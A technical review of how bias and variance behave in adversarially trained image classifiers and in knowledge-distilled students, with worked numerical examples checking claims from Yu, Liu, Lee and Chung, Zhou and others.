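Unlike adversarial perturbations, which are worst cases, most damage to real images does not depend on the model. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Every network is tested on the same corrupted images, so the ordinary decomposition applies unchanged.

Yu and colleagues found that adversarial training at small radii lowers both bias and variance on these images, but raises both on clean images. A little adversarial training can therefore help even when no attack is expected, if the images are likely to be of poor quality.

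Liu's accuracy figures for ResNet-18 are consistent with this. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 82.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.1% to 93.3%. Adding random Gaussian noise to half of the training images had a similar effect, giving 85.0% on corrupted images and 93.2% on clean ones.

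### Does bias or variance dominate?

Yu and colleagues found that bias dominates the clean error, but in experiments on learning-rate schedules and data augmentation, Liu reports that variance dominates it and that bias dominates only under attack.

The networks and training schedules differed, which may be the whole explanation, but Liu's printed formula could also matter. It uses plain distances where the decomposition needs squared distances, so its two sides are not equal. For the earlier fits of 0.6 and 1.2 with a label of 1, the average distance from the label is 0.3, but the mean prediction is 0.1 from the label and each fit is 0.3 from the mean prediction, which adds up to 0.4.

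If Liu's calculations followed the printed formula, the missing squares could reverse the comparison. Suppose there are ten test images. The mean prediction misses the label by 1 on one image and is exactly right on the other nine. Individual predictions lie 0.2 from the mean prediction on every image. With squared distances, the average bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so bias dominates. Without squaring, the bias is still 0.1 but the variance is 0.2, so variance seems to dominate. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, and bias may well be concentrated in a few difficult images.

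Liu also cites Yu and colleagues for the view that adversarial training raises variance and so causes overfitting. The clean curves from Yu and colleagues support the claim that it raises variance only at radii below the peak.

### A loss that almost removes the variance

When Liu trained networks with the "rescaled square loss", bias changed little as the training radius grew and variance was extremely low, on both clean and perturbed images. This loss compares the network's raw class scores with a target that is a fixed positive number for the true class and zero for the others. Accuracy under attack was higher than with cross-entropy, but clean accuracy was slightly lower.

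Liu infers that a robust model should have low variance and a small gap between clean and adversarial bias. These conditions are not enough, because a classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image has no variance and no gap even though it has learned nothing.

Low variance can also come from low confidence. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely networks, which give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Halving their log-odds changes these to 0.75 and 0.33:

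| Outputs | Bias | Variance | Risk | Networks that choose the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.405 | 0.245 | 0.650 | One of two |
| Less confident | 0.420 | 0.087 | 0.507 | One of two |

Variance falls by almost two thirds, although neither network changes its choice of class. Liu argues that the new loss works partly by limiting the size of the scores, and observes that it reduces confidence in the true class. Some of the drop in variance may therefore reflect this change of scale. The change of scale can't explain the whole benefit, because accuracy under attack also improved, and that depends only on which class has the highest score.

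### Wider networks

Robust classifiers tend to need more capacity than ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues varied their networks' width factor, which multiplies the number of channels, from 1 to 20. Their descriptions of the result conflict. They write in the introduction that greater width reduces variance but not bias, but in an appendix they write that bias falls with width and variance levels off.

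*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a reason to expect adversarial training to increase variance. Adversarial training assigns each perturbed image the label of the original, even though the perturbation may have changed the true class probabilities. The paper treats this mismatch as a form of label noise, which increases variance, and suggests that robust networks may have to be large to reduce the variance.

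Later evidence from Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, favours the appendix on bias. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten seeds each. They then counted the training images that all 60 networks got wrong and those that all 60 got right. Subtracting both counts from the 50,000 training images leaves those on which the networks were divided:

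| Architecture | All wrong | All right | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

The first column counts images that every network gets wrong. These errors behave like bias because a majority vote can't correct them. They fall by more than 80% from the smallest architecture to the largest, while the number of images on which the networks disagree rises by almost half.

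Such a large fall in shared errors is hard to reconcile with the view that capacity reduces only variance. But this comparison doesn't measure bias and variance, because the networks share one training set, they differ in training method as well as seed, and the errors are counted on training images. The architectures also differ in more than width.

### Early stopping and data augmentation

During adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed test images often peaks and then declines, while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Early stopping avoids it by using the network saved near the peak.

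In Liu's experiments with ordinary adversarial training of ResNet-18, the best network was 47.9% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 41.1% for the final one. On clean images, the best network was 81.5% accurate and the final one 84.0%. Early stopping therefore improved accuracy under attack but increased the clean error, so it probably did not lower both bias and variance on clean images.

Lower variance probably explains at least part of the improvement under attack. Lee and Chung measured adversarial variance and robust overfitting in four ResNet-18 students that learned from different robust teachers. Accuracy fell further from its peak in students with higher variance, dropping by 0.15, 0.20, 5.44 and 7.01 points at variances of 0.006, 0.027, 0.083 and 0.306. However, four students are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show how much the bias changed after the peak.

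The decline may not be permanent. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* describes it as the early part of a double descent over training time, in which test error rises and later falls again. If so, the gain from early stopping depends on how long training would otherwise have continued.

Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, has a clearer effect on variance. Liu found that random erasing, which blanks out part of each image, lowered variance on clean and perturbed images. In a separate test with cross-entropy, it reduced the gap between the best and final accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.8 points to 2.0. The best accuracy hardly changed, at 47.9% without erasing and 47.6% with it, so erasing helped mainly by reducing the loss of accuracy late in training.

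### More training data

Lee and Chung's December 2025 experiments also give a rough idea of how the size of the training set affects adversarial variance. They split CIFAR-10 into two to five parts and trained a student on each. The estimated variance was higher with five parts than with two for every teacher, rising from 0.306 to 0.645 in the largest case. They attribute the increase to the smaller training sets, but part of it comes from their estimator, which underestimates variance more with two models than with five.

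A correction multiplies the two-part estimate by 2 and the five-part estimate by 1.25. It is exact for squared loss but approximate for the cross-entropy variance used here. With the correction, the largest case rises only from 0.61 to 0.81. Across the four students, training on 25,000 images instead of 10,000 lowers the corrected adversarial variance by 16% to 44%, a smaller reduction than in the raw estimates.

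The extra data need not have labels. In one common method, a classifier trained on the labelled images assigns labels to unlabelled ones, and a second network is then adversarially trained on both sets. According to Lee and Chung, a WRN-28-10 network from 2019 that used unlabelled images reaches 89.7% accuracy on clean images and 59.5% under AutoAttack. Liu lists a wide residual network trained by TRADES, a standard method, at 84.9% and 53.1%. The networks and methods are not exactly matched, but the one that used unlabelled images is more accurate on both clean and attacked images, whereas early stopping improved accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy.

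An experimenter splitting that improvement into bias and variance might divide the labelled images between two networks but give both the same unlabelled images. This underestimates the variance, because the networks share any peculiarities of the unlabelled set. Suppose the choice of labelled images contributes 0.04 to the variance, the choice of unlabelled images contributes 0.05, and the two effects are independent. The true variance is 0.09, but comparing the two networks gives 0.04, and the other 0.05 is counted as bias. The lower figure is still correct for someone who will always use the same unlabelled set.

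Adversarial pre-training raises the same issue. The network first trains adversarially on another dataset, then continues training on the target images. If all the networks start from the same pre-trained weights, they will resemble each other partly for that reason. Lower measured variance then shows that the predictions depend less on the target images, but not that they would be stable if the pre-training were repeated on new data.

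### Newer networks

Robust classifiers have improved a great deal since 2021, partly because they are larger and partly because they train on synthetic images. Liu trained a WRN-28-10 network with a million images generated by a diffusion model and reached 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 62.0% under AutoAttack. A larger network with five million generated images reached 93.1% and 65.6%. The strongest teacher in Lee and Chung's experiments, which has 366 million weights, reached 93.7% and 73.7%.

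The clean accuracy of these networks is close to the 95.1% that Liu lists for an ordinary ResNet-18. Robustness at a radius of 8/255 therefore does not require the large clean bias that Yu and colleagues measured. Total clean error has fallen so far that bias must have fallen too, unless it was a much smaller part of the error in these designs from the start. How the remaining error divides between bias and variance is unknown, because nobody appears to have published both for robust networks trained on synthetic images or for robust transformers.

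No one appears to have published both the bias and the variance of students distilled from robust teachers. Lee and Chung define adversarial bias for such students but report only the variance.

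## Why does the variance rise and then fall?

Two common intuitions about adversarial training predict that clean test error grows with the training radius. In the first, adversarial training is a form of regularization that restricts the model, so bias should rise and variance should fall. In the second, the model has to bend its decision boundary around every perturbed training example. This makes the boundary jagged and causes it to differ more between training sets, so variance should rise.

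Test error alone can't show whether a change came from bias or variance. If the error rises from 0.10 to 0.30, bias may have risen from 0.05 to 0.28 while variance fell from 0.05 to 0.02, or bias may have stayed at 0.05 while variance rose to 0.25. In image classifiers, variance rises until about the robust interpolation threshold and then falls, which neither intuition predicts. Yu and colleagues use this pattern to test simpler models of adversarial training. If a model doesn't reproduce the pattern, it is missing something important. Even if it does, the cause may differ from the one in image classifiers.

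### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Yu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with random Gaussian noise in place of adversarial perturbations. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. In randomized smoothing, they drew new noise every time the network saw an image. For comparison, they also added noise to each image once and trained on the saved images.

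Fresh Gaussian noise reproduced the whole pattern, including the variance peak near the threshold. This noise doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses, so the peak doesn't require an adversary. With fixed noise, bias and variance both rose steadily, without a peak.

A model with one weight shows how differently the two kinds of noise act. Let the model be f(x) = θx, with a single training example x = 1 and label 1, and let the noise z be +s or −s with equal probability. With fixed noise, the model fits the one noisy input exactly, so θ = 1/(1 + z). With fresh noise, it minimises the average loss over both values of z, which is (1 − θ)² + s²θ². The second term penalises large weights, and the solution is θ = 1/(1 + s²). At the clean test input x = 1, this gives:

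| Noise | Size s | Fitted θ | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.25 | 0.80 or 1.33 | 0.004 | 0.071 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.67 or 2.00 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Fresh | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Fresh | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0 |

Fixed noise becomes part of the training set and the model memorises it, whereas fresh noise averages out and leaves only a penalty. The example shows why more fixed noise can keep adding variance, but it is too simple to show why variance rises at low levels of fresh noise.

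Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, analyse the cases in between for a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. With one noisy copy of each training example, test error peaks when the model has one trainable weight per example. With ten copies, it peaks at ten weights per example. As the number of copies grows without limit, adding them becomes equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights. The derivation relies on an unproved conjecture, but its results closely match simulations.

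In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the network trains on one noisy version of each image when the noise is fixed, and on 200 when the noise is fresh, one for each pass through the data. A network that can easily memorise one version may be unable to fit all 200, so only fresh noise may push it past its interpolation threshold.

Fresh randomness alone is not enough, however. Yu and colleagues also trained networks with AugMix, which blends randomly altered versions of each image. Bias and variance both fell as they made the alterations more severe.

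### Jagged boundaries in two dimensions

The jagged-boundary intuition is usually illustrated with points on a plane. If the radius limits the change to each coordinate, the permitted perturbations of a point form a square around it, and the classifier's boundary has to stay outside every square.

Yu and colleagues tested this picture in an experiment. They drew inputs uniformly from the square between −1 and 1 and labelled them by the sign of x₁ − x₂. They left a margin of 1/4 along the diagonal, so no inputs had |x₁ − x₂| below 0.177. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 20 points, using perturbation radii from 0 to 0.5, and tested it on 10,000 points.

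A jagged boundary creates errors. For example, with a radius of 0.25, the box around a training point at (0.2, 0) reaches (−0.05, 0.25), which is well inside the other class. A network that fits the whole box will misclassify test points near that corner. A different training set has points elsewhere, so the resulting boundary bends in other places.

The intuition therefore predicts rising variance, and in two dimensions variance did rise steadily. The paper's text and table disagree about which properties of the image results are missing here. According to the text, bias no longer dominates the error. The table, which agrees with the plotted curves, shows that bias still dominates and that the missing properties are the variance peak and its match with the interpolation threshold.

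At a radius of 0.5, each box is half as wide as the square, so boxes from opposite classes almost certainly overlap and no classifier can fit them all. Yet variance was still rising at this radius, so it does not start to fall as soon as the perturbed data become impossible to fit. It would have to fall eventually, because at a radius of 2 every box covers the entire square and the network can do no better than predict the same probabilities everywhere.

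The variance peak returned when Yu and colleagues moved to 20 dimensions. In their experiments, it appeared with ten or more dimensions but not with five or fewer. They conclude that the two-dimensional case is a poor guide to adversarial training on images.

However, they changed the number of training points and the definition of the margin as well as the dimension. They used ten training points per dimension, so the 20-dimensional problem had 200. In two dimensions, an adversary must change both coordinates by at least 0.088 to move a point across the true boundary. In 20 dimensions, changing every coordinate by 0.056 can be enough, so the same radius is a stronger attack.

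### Logistic regression

For a linear classifier we can solve the adversary's problem exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let θ be the weights. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y x · θ)), which falls as the margin y x · θ rises. An adversary with Euclidean radius ε therefore makes the margin as small as possible. A perturbation δ changes it by y δ · θ, which is never below −ε‖θ‖, and δ = −yεθ/‖θ‖ reaches that limit. The robust loss is

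log(1 + exp(−y x · θ + ε‖θ‖)).

The adversary subtracts the radius ε times the length of the weights from the margin. If the weights are (3, 4), which have length 5, and the margin is 2, a radius of 0.1 lowers the margin to 1.5 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.201. At a radius of 0.4 the margin is zero, because the example lies 2/5 = 0.4 from the decision boundary.

If some linear boundary keeps every training example more than ε away on the correct side, scaling up the weights brings the robust loss as close to zero as we like. The threshold for ε is therefore the maximum margin, the greatest distance that any linear boundary can keep from all the examples while classifying them correctly. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves for the closely related exponential loss that no finite weights are optimal when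 ε is below this margin. When ε is above it, there is a unique finite solution, the same as for clean training with a penalty on the length of the weights.

Yu and colleagues used the cross-entropy decomposition to test logistic regression on two artificial problems. The first was a mixture of two Gaussians with 100 training examples and 100 features. The class centres lay in opposite directions from the origin, each at distance 1, and the noise in each feature had a standard deviation of 0.7. The second problem had 150 examples and 100 features. One "robust" feature matched the label 95% of the time, and the other 99 each carried a weak signal.

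In both, variance peaked at the interpolation threshold and bias was the larger term. The peak therefore doesn't require a neural network. The only difference from the image results was that bias dipped at small radii before rising. Yu and colleagues attribute the dip to the simplicity of the data: a linear classifier is already optimal, so a small radius doesn't push it towards a boundary of the wrong shape.

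The second problem also has less conflict between accuracy and robustness than its design suggests. With the stated parameters, the 99 weak features together identify the class only 84% of the time. The best classifier using all the features reaches 96%, barely above the 95% that the robust feature achieves alone.

The fall in variance follows from the formula. Let m be the average of y x over the training examples. Moving the weights a short distance s from zero along a unit vector u changes the average robust loss by about (s/2)(ε − u · m). Once ε exceeds the length of m, no direction lowers the loss, and zero weights are optimal because the loss is convex. In the Gaussian mixture, the length of m is about √(1 + 0.7²) = 1.22. When ε is larger than this, every model gives both classes a probability of 1/2, so the variance is zero and the bias is log 2, or 0.693.

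The interpolation threshold comes earlier, at a radius of about 0.71 for this mixture. That value comes from a formula that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) derive in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* for the case where the numbers of examples and features are both very large.

### Confidence can produce the peak

The rise below the threshold is harder to explain. Li and colleagues show that adversarial training converges to the same boundary as clean training when the Euclidean radius is below the maximum margin. Consistent with this, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that clean accuracy doesn't change with the radius in this range. After long training, a rise in variance can therefore come from models becoming more confident, but not from their boundaries disagreeing more.

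Suppose each of two equally likely training sets contains one example at distance 1 from the origin, but in different directions. A test input lies 0.1 from both models' boundaries, on opposite sides. If we run gradient descent with small steps on the exponential loss, the weights have length log(1 + (1 − ε)²T)/(1 − ε), where T is the step size times the number of steps. With T = 1,000, the weights and the cross-entropy variance are:

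| Training radius | Length of weights | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 | 18.6 | 0.380 |
| 0.95 | 25.1 | 0.638 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.110 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

Variance peaks just below the threshold, although the two boundaries are the same at every radius below 1. As the adversary reduces the margin, the model needs larger weights to reach the same loss. Very close to the threshold, the gradient is too weak for the weights to grow much in the time available.

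This may account for part of the peak that Yu and colleagues found in logistic regression. It can't be the whole explanation for image classifiers, because their clean error rate rises even below the threshold, which means their boundaries must also change.

### A larger radius as lower capacity

Yu and colleagues propose that raising the radius has a similar effect to shrinking the network. A narrower network has less capacity to fit the same data, and a larger radius gives the same network more to fit, because it must fit a region around each image. In ordinary training, variance peaks at an intermediate width, near the point where the network can only just fit its training set. If they are right, variance should also peak as the radius grows and fitting these regions uses up the network's spare capacity.

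The usual explanation for such a peak is about capacity. A model with too little capacity to fit its training set can't follow the random quirks of that sample. A model that can only just fit the data has few ways to do so, and it has to follow those quirks. A model with capacity to spare can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one.

Early stopping provides some evidence that the variance peak is tied to the interpolation threshold. When Yu and colleagues used networks from halfway through training, both moved to a smaller perturbation radius. The peak also stayed near the threshold when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm instead of the change to each pixel, and when they measured cross-entropy variance instead of squared-loss variance.

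The experiment on network width fits the analogy with ordinary training less well. At a radius of 8/255, variance rose until the networks were about four times the basic width, just wide enough to fit the perturbed training data, and then levelled off. If the analogy were exact, variance should have fallen as the networks grew wider still.

The proposal also lacks a separate measure of effective capacity. If we judge capacity by whether the network fits its perturbed training data, then calling the peak's position near the threshold a capacity effect restates the observation to be explained and adds no new prediction. A proper test would measure capacity another way and use that measure to predict where the peak will occur for a new network or dataset.

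Lower capacity also doesn't explain why bias is already large at radii where the network still fits almost all its perturbed training images. Yu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training imposes a strong implicit regularization, but they don't identify it.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* treats the mismatch between perturbed images and their original labels as label noise, and this noise could also explain the rise in variance. But the mismatch should keep growing with the radius, so something else would have to cause the fall. Lower effective capacity could do so by preventing the model from memorising the noisy labels.

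### Exact results for simple models

In linear regression with more parameters than examples, the variance doesn't rise before it falls. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a threshold radius, adversarial training gives the same solution as choosing the smallest weights that fit the clean data exactly. For one example with x = 1 and y = 1, the robust loss at radius ε is (|1 − θ| + ε|θ|)², which is minimized at θ = 1 when ε < 1 and at θ = 0 when ε > 1. The model doesn't change below the threshold, so its bias and variance stay constant. With many training examples this range can be very short, because one awkward example can end it.

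*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) points out that a linear classifier can fit a perturbed training set perfectly because it only has to get the sign right. In regression, by contrast, the adversary can always shift the prediction away from the label unless the weights are zero.

Exact results for large problems support part of the capacity account. Javanmard and colleagues calculated how the clean risk of adversarially trained linear regression varies with the number of parameters per example. The risk has a double-descent peak that moves towards larger models as the radius grows. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found the same shift in the adversarial risk of random-feature models, where the peak is at one parameter per example without an adversary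 and moves further above one as the adversary gets stronger. We would expect this shift if a larger radius used up capacity.

But a peak across model sizes does not guarantee a peak across radii. If the peak gets lower as it moves, the risk of a model of fixed size can keep falling as the radius grows. In Javanmard and colleagues' calculations for models with more parameters than examples, clean risk fell as the radius grew from small to moderate values. Both analyses also plot total risk, so they don't show how much of the change comes from variance.

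Donhauser and colleagues show that variance from label noise can't be the full explanation. They derived the robust risk of linear regression trained on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights. Even with no label noise, a positive penalty gave lower robust risk than fitting the data exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that this result doesn't rule out better performance from other models that fit the data exactly.

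The shape of the accuracy curve also depends on the type of perturbation. Under Euclidean attacks, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that clean accuracy was flat below the interpolation threshold and rose above it. When they instead limited the change to each feature, accuracy fell in the region below the threshold, then rose, then fell again. A single explanation based on capacity would have to account for both patterns.

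None of these exact results shows that the variance rises and then falls as the training radius grows. For logistic regression, a derivation would have to follow the training process, because below the threshold the weights depend on when training stops. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) takes this approach and derives the exact dynamics of adversarial training under stochastic gradient descent.

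## How does distillation change a student's bias and variance?

A student's predictions depend on both its training set and its teacher, so in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, Zhou and colleagues average over both when they decompose the student's cross-entropy loss. They conclude that distillation lowers variance and raises bias, but neither conclusion follows from the decomposition itself.

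### Averaging over teachers and training sets

Let p_D,M be the class probabilities from a student that learned from training set D and teacher model M, and let p̄_KD be the geometric mean prediction over all pairs of D and M. The KL decomposition requires only that the predictions be independent of the test label, so it applies here unchanged:

expected loss = H(y) + KL(y‖p̄_KD) + E_D,M[KL(p̄_KD‖p_D,M)].

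The decomposition splits the student's expected loss into noise, bias and variance. Zhou and colleagues use labels that name a single class, which makes the noise term H(y) zero, so any real label noise ends up in the bias. The teacher usually depends on the training set D, because teacher and student often learn from the same data. In that case, the average runs over the pairs of teacher and training set that occur together.

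To compare this with direct training, let p̄_direct be the geometric mean prediction of models trained on the labels alone. If the true class is c, the student's bias is −log p̄_KD,c. Adding and subtracting log p̄_direct,c gives

student's bias = −log p̄_direct,c + log(p̄_direct,c / p̄_KD,c).

The first term is the bias of direct training, and the second is the change due to distillation. If the average directly trained model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the average student gives it 0.8, the bias rises by 0.118, from 0.105 to 0.223. If the probabilities were swapped, the bias would fall by the same amount, so the algebra alone doesn't determine whether distillation raises or lowers the bias.

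### The two assumptions

Zhou and colleagues assume that a distilled student's variance over training sets and teachers is no larger than the variance of direct training (Assumption 1). They support this by citing findings that soft labels improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) and that distillation makes predictions more consistent under adversarial noise. But well-calibrated models can still disagree with each other, and a model whose predictions barely change when its input is perturbed can still change a lot when retrained on new data.

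Retraining experiments give more direct support. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured "churn", the share of test examples on which two training runs of the same method predict different classes. Learning from an ensemble of two teachers reduced churn from 26.8% to 18.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.2% to 12.9% on ImageNet. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018), having two networks learn from each other during training reduced the average difference between the predictions of retrained models by 35% on a dataset of advertising clicks.

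These experiments kept the training data fixed, so they cover only part of the variance in Assumption 1. The result can also depend on the measure. On iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that churn fell from 27.0% to 25.3%, but a measure comparing the models' rescaled probabilities rose from 71.3% to 73.2%.

Zhou and colleagues argue that distillation raises bias because the average directly trained network converges to the one-hot labels, while the average student converges to the soft labels, which are further from the truth. This is plausible for training images, where a large network can fit its targets. On test images, a directly trained network can be confidently wrong, in which case a softer prediction has lower bias.

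Suppose the average directly trained network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on nine test images and 0.02 on the tenth. The average student gives it 0.9 on the first nine and 0.2 on the tenth. The student's bias is higher on the first nine images, but its average bias over all ten is 0.256, compared with 0.400 for direct training.

Students don't always match their teachers' soft labels either. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that agreement between student and teacher kept rising as the teacher grew to an ensemble of 12 networks, so students of smaller ensembles had not fully matched their teachers.

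### Linear models

In simple models we can work out the effects on bias and variance exactly. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) studies generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher uses all the input features and the student uses only some. The paper proves that a student trained on the teacher's predictions converges to the same weights as one trained on the labels.

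This happens because the best-fitting teacher's errors are uncorrelated with every feature it uses, including those the student sees. Replacing the labels with the teacher's predictions therefore leaves the equations for the student's weights unchanged. If the teacher and both students fit the same finite dataset to convergence, distillation changes neither bias nor variance.

Before convergence, distillation reduces noise. Suppose the student can learn only one number, the average label. Each label is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is 0.8 for half of the inputs and 0.2 for the other half. A single label has a variance of 0.25, while the probability supplied by a perfect teacher has a variance of 0.09. If the student averages 100 fresh examples, its estimate has a variance of 0.0025 with labels and 0.0009 with the teacher's probabilities. The estimate is correct on average in both cases,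 so distillation lowers variance without raising bias.

Regularization produces the tradeoff that Zhou and colleagues describe. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) studies regularized linear regression where the teacher and student are the same kind of model. It proves that the student's squared bias rises and its variance due to label noise falls as it imitates the teacher more closely.

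A model with one weight shows why. Suppose the true weight is 1, the unregularized estimate is correct on average, and the regularization multiplies that estimate by 0.8. A student that learns only from the teacher's predictions goes through the same shrinkage again, so its weight is 0.64 times the original estimate:

| Variance of the original estimate | Model | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
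| 1 | Teacher | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| 1 | Student | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.539 |
| 0.1 | Teacher | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | Student | 0.130 | 0.041 | 0.171 |

The second round of shrinkage helps when the labels are noisy and hurts when they are nearly clean. Without regularization, the student would copy the teacher.

The closest measurement for neural networks is of label smoothing, which mixes each one-hot label with equal probabilities for all classes. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) found that more smoothing lowered variance and raised bias on CIFAR-10. Smoothed labels are soft labels made without a teacher, so this result doesn't include the variance from changing the teacher.

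### Regularization samples

Zhou and colleagues also look for the tradeoff in individual training examples. They write the distillation loss as the ordinary label loss plus a remainder:

L_KD = L_CE + (L_KD − L_CE).

They associate the label loss L_CE with reducing bias and the rest of the loss with reducing variance. For each example, they compare the gradients of the two parts with respect to the student's score for the true class.

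Let s and t be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the true class. At temperature 1, the gradient of L_CE is s − 1 and the gradient of L_KD is s − t. The two parts therefore have gradients

a = s − 1 and b = (s − t) − (s − 1) = 1 − t.

Gradient descent moves the score in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a raises the score for the true class and b lowers it. Here is one example of each kind:

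| | Teacher, t | Student, s | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Regularization sample | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The distillation loss raises the student's confidence in the first row, where the pull towards the label is stronger, and lowers it in the second, where the opposing gradient is stronger.

The paper defines a regularization sample by the condition b > a. At temperature 1, b is never negative and a is never positive, so this condition would include practically every example. Zhou and colleagues must mean |b| > |a|, which requires 1 − t > 1 − s, or equivalently s > t. A regularization sample is therefore an example on which the student is more confident in the true class than the teacher.

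At a higher temperature T, the gradient of L_KD is T(s_T − t_T), where s_T and t_T are the softened probabilities. a and b are guaranteed to have opposite signs only at temperature 1, although Zhou and colleagues say they always do. For example, with two classes, a temperature of 4, s = 0.9 and t = 0.99, the softened probabilities are 0.634 and 0.759, which gives a = −0.1 and b = −0.4. Both gradients raise the student's confidence, but b is larger in magnitude, so comparing magnitudes would count this as a regularization sample even though the soft label doesn't oppose the true label. The published counts use temperatures of 2, 4 and 6, so they may depend on how the code compared a and b.

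### Counts on CIFAR-100

Zhou and colleagues counted regularization samples among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. The teacher was WRN-40-2, a wide residual network with 40 layers, and the student was WRN-16-2, which has 16. They compared a teacher trained on ordinary labels with one trained on smoothed labels, averaging over five runs:

| Temperature | Samples, ordinary teacher | Samples, smoothed teacher | Student accuracy, ordinary teacher | Student accuracy, smoothed teacher |
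|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,379 | 25,235 | 74.79% | 74.62% |
| 4 | 17,709 | 24,775 | 74.92% | 74.59% |
| 6 | 17,408 | 24,538 | 75.10% | 74.46% |

Direct training gave the student 73.26% accuracy, so distillation helped in every case. Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy from 75.61% to 76.55% but made the teacher less useful to the student.

Label smoothing raises the number of regularization samples by making the teacher less confident. Under the definition in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), a smoothing weight of 0.1 with 100 classes lowers the target for the true class from 1 to 0.901. A student that gives that class a probability of 0.95 is less confident than an ordinary teacher at 0.99 but more confident than a smoothed teacher at 0.901. At temperature 1, switching to the smoothed teacher therefore makes the example a regularization sample, even if the student stays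 the same.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that at a fixed temperature, having more regularization samples is associated with lower accuracy. Their evidence is three comparisons that all apply smoothing to the teacher, which changes the soft labels in ways besides the number of regularization samples. The association also doesn't hold across temperatures. With the ordinary teacher, temperature 2 gives both the fewest regularization samples and the lowest accuracy.

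A better test is to change which examples receive the distillation loss. At temperature 4, Zhou and colleagues kept the ordinary label loss on every image and varied the rest:

| Where the distillation loss applies | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (direct training) | 73.26% |
| All images, but without its gradient on the true class's score | 73.51% |
| Regularization samples only | 73.86% |
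| All except regularization samples | 74.59% |
| All images | 74.92% |

Removing distillation from the regularization samples lowered accuracy by 0.33 points, to the same 74.59% that the smoothed teacher gave. If these samples were harmful, accuracy would have risen. Accuracy also fell steadily as the share of these samples without distillation rose from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%. So the extra regularization samples under a smoothed teacher may result from its less useful soft labels rather than cause the lower accuracy.

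Hinton and colleagues emphasised the information that a teacher's probabilities carry about similarities between the wrong classes. For the second row, Zhou and colleagues kept that information but removed the distillation gradient on the true class's score, and only 0.25 points of the 1.66-point gain remained.

### Weighted soft labels

Since removing distillation from regularization samples lowers accuracy, Zhou and colleagues reduce its weight there instead. They multiply each example's distillation loss by

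w = 1 − exp(−log s / log t),

where s and t are again the true-class probabilities at temperature 1. The ratio log s / log t is the student's label loss divided by the teacher's. For the ordinary example above, with s = 0.5 and t = 0.7, the weight is 0.86. For the regularization sample, with s = 0.9, it is 0.26. If the student and teacher are equally confident, it is 0.63.

The full training loss is L_CE + αwL_KD, and α is 2.25 on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on ImageNet. The weighting improved accuracy in all of these comparisons:

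| Dataset | Teacher and student | Standard distillation | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | 74.92% | 75.78% |
| CIFAR-100, smoothed teacher | WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | 74.59% | 75.60% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 70.67% | 72.04% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 to MobileNet-v1 | 70.49% | 71.52% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 12-layer to 3-layer BERT | 75.50% | 76.28% |

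The method clearly works, but these results don't establish that it works by balancing bias and variance. Weighting raised accuracy by 0.60 points when Zhou and colleagues applied distillation only to regularization samples, and by 0.76 points when they excluded those samples. The benefit was therefore at least as large without any regularization samples to weaken.

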